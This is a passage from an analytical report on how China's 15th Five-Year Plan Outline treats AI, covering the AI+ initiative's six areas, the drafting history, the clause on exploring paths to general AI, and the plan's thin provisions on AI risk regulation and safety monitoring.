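It will be difficult to judge whether any of this works, because the box on infrastructure sets targets for 5G base stations (500,000 of an advanced type) and fibre-optic ports (one million), but none for computing capacity or the share of it in use. A target for capacity alone could encourage the overbuilding that the planners want to stop. A target for use would be more helpful, but officials would have to agree on how to measure it and publish the results. Local officials can also still cite the exception for short delays to justify building their own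 data centres.

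## How AI became a programme for the whole economy in the 15th Plan

Chapter 12 of the 15th Outline presents computing power, models and data as the base for digital development. Chapter 13 covers the AI+ initiative (“人工智能+”行动), the programme the government wants to build on that base to apply AI across science, industry, consumption, welfare, governance and international cooperation. The NDRC did not invent the initiative, which Premier Li Qiang announced in the government's work report of March 2024. Both the State Council and the Party had issued texts on it before the Outline reached the legislature in 2026.

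### The drafting calendar

| Date | Step | Contribution on AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Government work report | The name "AI+" |
| 20 May to 20 June 2025 | Online consultation on the 15th Plan | Public comments on the plan as a whole |
| August 2025 | State Council's opinions on AI+ | Six areas, with targets for 2027 and 2030 |
| October 2025 | Party's Recommendations | An instruction to carry out AI+ in full |
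| 5 March 2026 | Draft Outline goes to the NPC | A chapter on AI+ and a box on the six areas |
| 12 March 2026 | NPC approves the Outline | One new research topic, "physical AI" |

The State Council's opinions of August 2025 turned AI+ from a slogan into a programme. They divided it into six areas and set targets for the use of intelligent devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. They also made the NDRC responsible for coordinating the work.

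Two months later the Party's Recommendations called for full implementation of AI+. The Outline follows them closely on AI. Chapter 13 opens by calling for combining AI with industry, culture, welfare and social governance, and for seizing the "commanding heights" of its industrial application, nearly all in wording taken from the Recommendations. The six headings in the plan's box on AI+ come, in the same order, from the State Council's opinions, as do details such as AI study companions for pupils and health assistants for residents.

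The name, structure and much of the wording of AI+ were therefore settled before the NDRC finished its draft. The drafters mostly connected the programme to the rest of the plan, where AI also appears in the chapters on university courses, vocational training, public procurement, overseas investment and employment. These links give the programme a stronger claim on central funds and on the ministries' special plans.

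Comparing the texts can still understate the NDRC's influence. As the coordinator of AI+, the commission probably helped prepare the State Council's opinions. If so, some of the wording it appears to have taken from them was its own. Any influence it had during the preliminary research is also hard to trace in the published documents.

The legislature changed very little in the draft's three chapters on digital technology. The adopted text, published in the same gazette as Li's explanation of the planning law, replaces "mobile payments" with "digital payments", for example. The main addition on AI is in a box on new industries, where the entry on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) now includes in-depth research on "physical AI". The provisions on general AI and on risk passed unchanged.

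### From a research field to a programme of use

Box 10 of the Outline sets out the six areas.

| Area of AI+ | Examples of what the entry asks for |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for science, research platforms, scientific datasets |
| Industry | AI in factory design, testing and production; control of power grids; crop and livestock breeding |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, robots, companion apps, centres where people can try AI products |
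| Welfare | AI teachers, support for diagnosis in local clinics, robots for dangerous jobs |
| Governance | Market and workplace safety inspection, disaster relief, policing, environmental protection |
| Global cooperation | A World AI Cooperation Organisation, shared technical standards, open-source communities |

The 15th Plan includes AI+ but also keeps AI on its list of frontier fields, in Box 8. AI is the first of eight entries there and still takes up a single sentence. Its goals are high-performance AI chips, reliable basic software, new model architectures, algorithms whose decisions people can interpret, and research on data governance and safety. A laboratory designing such an algorithm is working in a frontier field, while a rural clinic using AI to help diagnose patients is taking part in AI+.

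AI+ also differs from the listing of AI as a digital industry because it mainly concerns organisations that use AI. The target for core digital industries does not measure these organisations' gains, and neither do any numbers in Box 10. The drafters kept the State Council's six areas but left out its targets of 70% and 90%. They may have thought the rates too hard to define for a plan that the legislature approves and later evaluates. The State Council's opinions are a stricter standard for judging AI+ than the Outline, although the Outline has higher status.

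### Counting the mentions

Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. The count depends on the version and language. In the adopted Chinese text, 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) appears 53 times in the first 50 of the plan's 62 chapters.

Of those 53 mentions, 40 are in the part on digital development, including 17 in Box 10. Seven of those 17 are in the box's title and its six headings. If the drafters had written the six areas as one paragraph, there would have been several fewer mentions without any change in policy.

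The count also misses related words. The 15th Outline often uses 数智 ("digital and intelligent") and has separate terms for embodied AI and agents. The 14th Outline often called products and services "smart" without naming AI. The ninefold rise in mentions is therefore good evidence that AI became more prominent, but not that the government's effort or spending rose nearly as much.

Thirteen of the mentions of AI are outside the digital part. They include an instruction to create university courses in AI by "extraordinary" means, and a programme of 200 vocational training bases for AI, chips, low-altitude aviation and other industries. Planners dealing with schools or jobs now have their own AI tasks, whereas the 2021 plan largely kept AI to the science and digital economy chapters.

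### The clause on general AI

Section 2 of Chapter 12 covers models and algorithms. It calls for breakthroughs in basic theory, better model architectures and more efficient methods of training and running models. Efficiency is a natural priority under the American chip controls. The section also calls for developers of models, chips, cloud services and applications to work together.

The section then encourages innovation in four areas: models that handle several kinds of data (such as text and images), agents, embodied AI, and groups of AI systems that act together. The same sentence ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". 通用人工智能 is the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The 14th Outline had no such clause.

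On one reading, the clause is a sign that the Chinese state now wants AGI. Drafters weigh the wording of a Five-Year Plan carefully, and ministries and provinces look to it for permission as well as instructions. A research institute seeking money for AGI work can now cite the Outline. Other parts of the chapter, including the study of "ultra-large" computing clusters, would also help such work.

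The other reading treats the clause as a minor item in a plan about applying AI, and the Chinese wording mostly supports it. The verb 探索 ("explore") is among the weakest in Chinese planning documents, much weaker than "build" or "achieve", and its object is the paths to general AI, not general AI itself. The plan attaches no project, budget, date or responsible body to the clause. The next sentence returns to practical matters, calling for general-purpose models to develop alongside industry-specific ones and to improve through use in "high-value" settings.

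The term was not new in Chinese policy either. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI. The clause in the Outline is therefore weak evidence of a change of mind in 2026, and better evidence that an existing interest had lasted three years without becoming a programme.

The plan uses a stronger verb in Box 8's list of national research priorities, in the entry on brain science, under which researchers are to "build" (构建) brain-inspired general intelligence systems. But brain-inspired research is a long-standing field with its own methods, and the entry is mainly about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases.

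Together, the two passages show that the government supports research into general AI and wants to keep several technical routes open, but they do not amount to a state project to build AGI. A developer such as DeepSeek can still pursue AGI as its own goal, so the passages are not evidence that Chinese companies lack that ambition.

### What the plan says about AI risk

The 14th Outline contained little on the risks of AI and no general system for managing them. Its chapter on the digital environment called for faster innovation in AI safety technology as part of network security. The Outline also proposed rules and ethical review for a few uses of technology, such as driverless vehicles and online medicine.

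Section 2 of Chapter 14 in the new plan goes further. It asks the government to improve laws, policies, standards of use and ethical guidelines for AI, a list that comes from the Party's Recommendations. It then names three regulatory tools:

- **Algorithm registration:** companies file information about certain algorithms with the authorities.
- **Transparency management:** companies disclose how their systems work or that they are in use.
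- **Security assessment:** a developer or regulator examines a system for risks, which in China include prohibited political content as well as technical faults.

The plan uses the verb 健全 ("improve" or "complete") for these tools because they already exist. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has run a register of algorithms since 2022 and requires security assessments of some generative AI services. The NDRC wrote that agency's system into the plan.

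The wording is more tentative for newer ideas. The government will "promote the establishment" of risk management over the whole life cycle of AI, normally from design and training to use and withdrawal. It will "explore" rules on who owns what AI produces, and on the rights and duties of developers, operators and users. The section also calls for a system of safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The State Council's opinions had already proposed such a system, and the 14th Outline used similar terms for attacks on computer networks.

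Such a system could matter a great deal if officials build it well. It would have to detect when a model was behaving dangerously or criminals were misusing it, warn people with the authority to act, and give them a way to restrict or shut down the service. The plan doesn't say who is responsible for any of these steps. It also doesn't define an AI emergency, so the term could cover a leak of personal data or the loss of control over a powerful model.

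The section also lacks capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. An example is being able to help make a biological weapon. The nearest equivalent is a proposal to manage the application of technology by grades, which would probably put stricter rules on AI in a hospital than in a video game. Grading by use suits most everyday harms but works less well for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot foresee every use.

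Chapter 12 does call for a system to evaluate models' capabilities. The system could supply the measurements needed to apply thresholds, but the drafters placed it in the section on improving models and did not link it to the rules on risk. Officials could use it simply to compare Chinese models with each other or with American ones.

Some of these gaps are normal for a Five-Year Plan. An Outline rarely names a responsible body for each task, and most tasks have no deadline before the end of the period. Regulators can add thresholds and duties in separate rules. But the plan gives exact figures for base stations, sewage pipes and air pollution, so its drafters could be specific where they and the ministries had agreed on what they wanted. They may not have agreed on what they wanted for AI risk.

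The plan is a little more concrete on jobs. Chapter 41 calls for a response to AI's effect on employment, and a box in that chapter provides for a mechanism to survey the effect, along with retraining and support for workers who must change jobs. The government also wants AI to create work. Box 10 directs robots towards dangerous jobs and those that employers struggle to fill, which is a sensible place to begin, though the plan cannot stop companies from using the same robots where workers are plentiful.

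### Putting AI+ into practice

The NDRC explained its next steps at a press conference on 3 November 2026. The aim is to foster new drivers of economic growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the Department of Innovation and High-Technology Development, gave the details and, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026), divided the work into "points", "lines" and "surfaces".

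The points are trials of AI in particular settings, starting with mining, work at height and emergency rescue. Wang described the priority as work that is dangerous, dirty, tiring, complicated or difficult. This priority follows the Outline's passage on robots for hazardous jobs and narrows it to a few cases that officials can organise and inspect. The choice is also politically convenient, because few people will object to machines taking over the most dangerous tasks in a coal mine.

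The NDRC will continue to build national test bases for AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare, as Chapter 13 of the Outline requires. These bases help companies take a technology from the laboratory to regular use. They provide computing power, models and data for problems that many companies in an industry share, so that each company does not have to solve them alone.

Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that China has more than 30 of these bases. In Jinan, in the eastern province of Shandong, Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software, covering product design, production control and business management. It plans 20 demonstration projects for other companies to copy. The success of the bases will depend on how many companies copy such projects, which is harder to count than the number of bases.

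The surfaces are policies that apply across industries. The NDRC promised detailed plans for the main sectors and a guide classifying the uses of AI. By December the government had issued plans for AI in manufacturing, transport and resource recycling, among other sectors. Chongqing had also published its own five-year AI plan, which emphasises embodied AI and industry-specific agents. These documents give AI+ the detail that the Outline lacks, and they leave much of the choice of tasks to ministries and local governments.

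The NDRC claims that the overall "penetration rate" of AI in key industries has passed 80%. Xinhua does not define the rate or list the industries. If the figure is the share of companies that use any AI at all, a factory where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as a factory that runs its production line with AI. The figure is also not comparable with the State Council's 70% target for 2027, which concerns intelligent devices and agents.

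The rest of the NDRC's programme suggests that much of this use is still shallow, because companies that already relied on AI for their main work would have less need for trials, demonstration projects and test bases to lower the cost of starting. Wang said that AI had moved beyond isolated pilots to several linked stages of research, production and distribution. That may be true of the leading companies, and a survey of how much work AI does in each industry would show whether it is true of the others.

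Wang also said that China would strengthen AI regulation by 2030, but the press reports contain no details comparable to the list of trials and test bases. The ministry coordinating AI+ has so far been much more specific about spreading the technology than about controlling its risks, partly because the internet regulator handles much of the supervision of AI.
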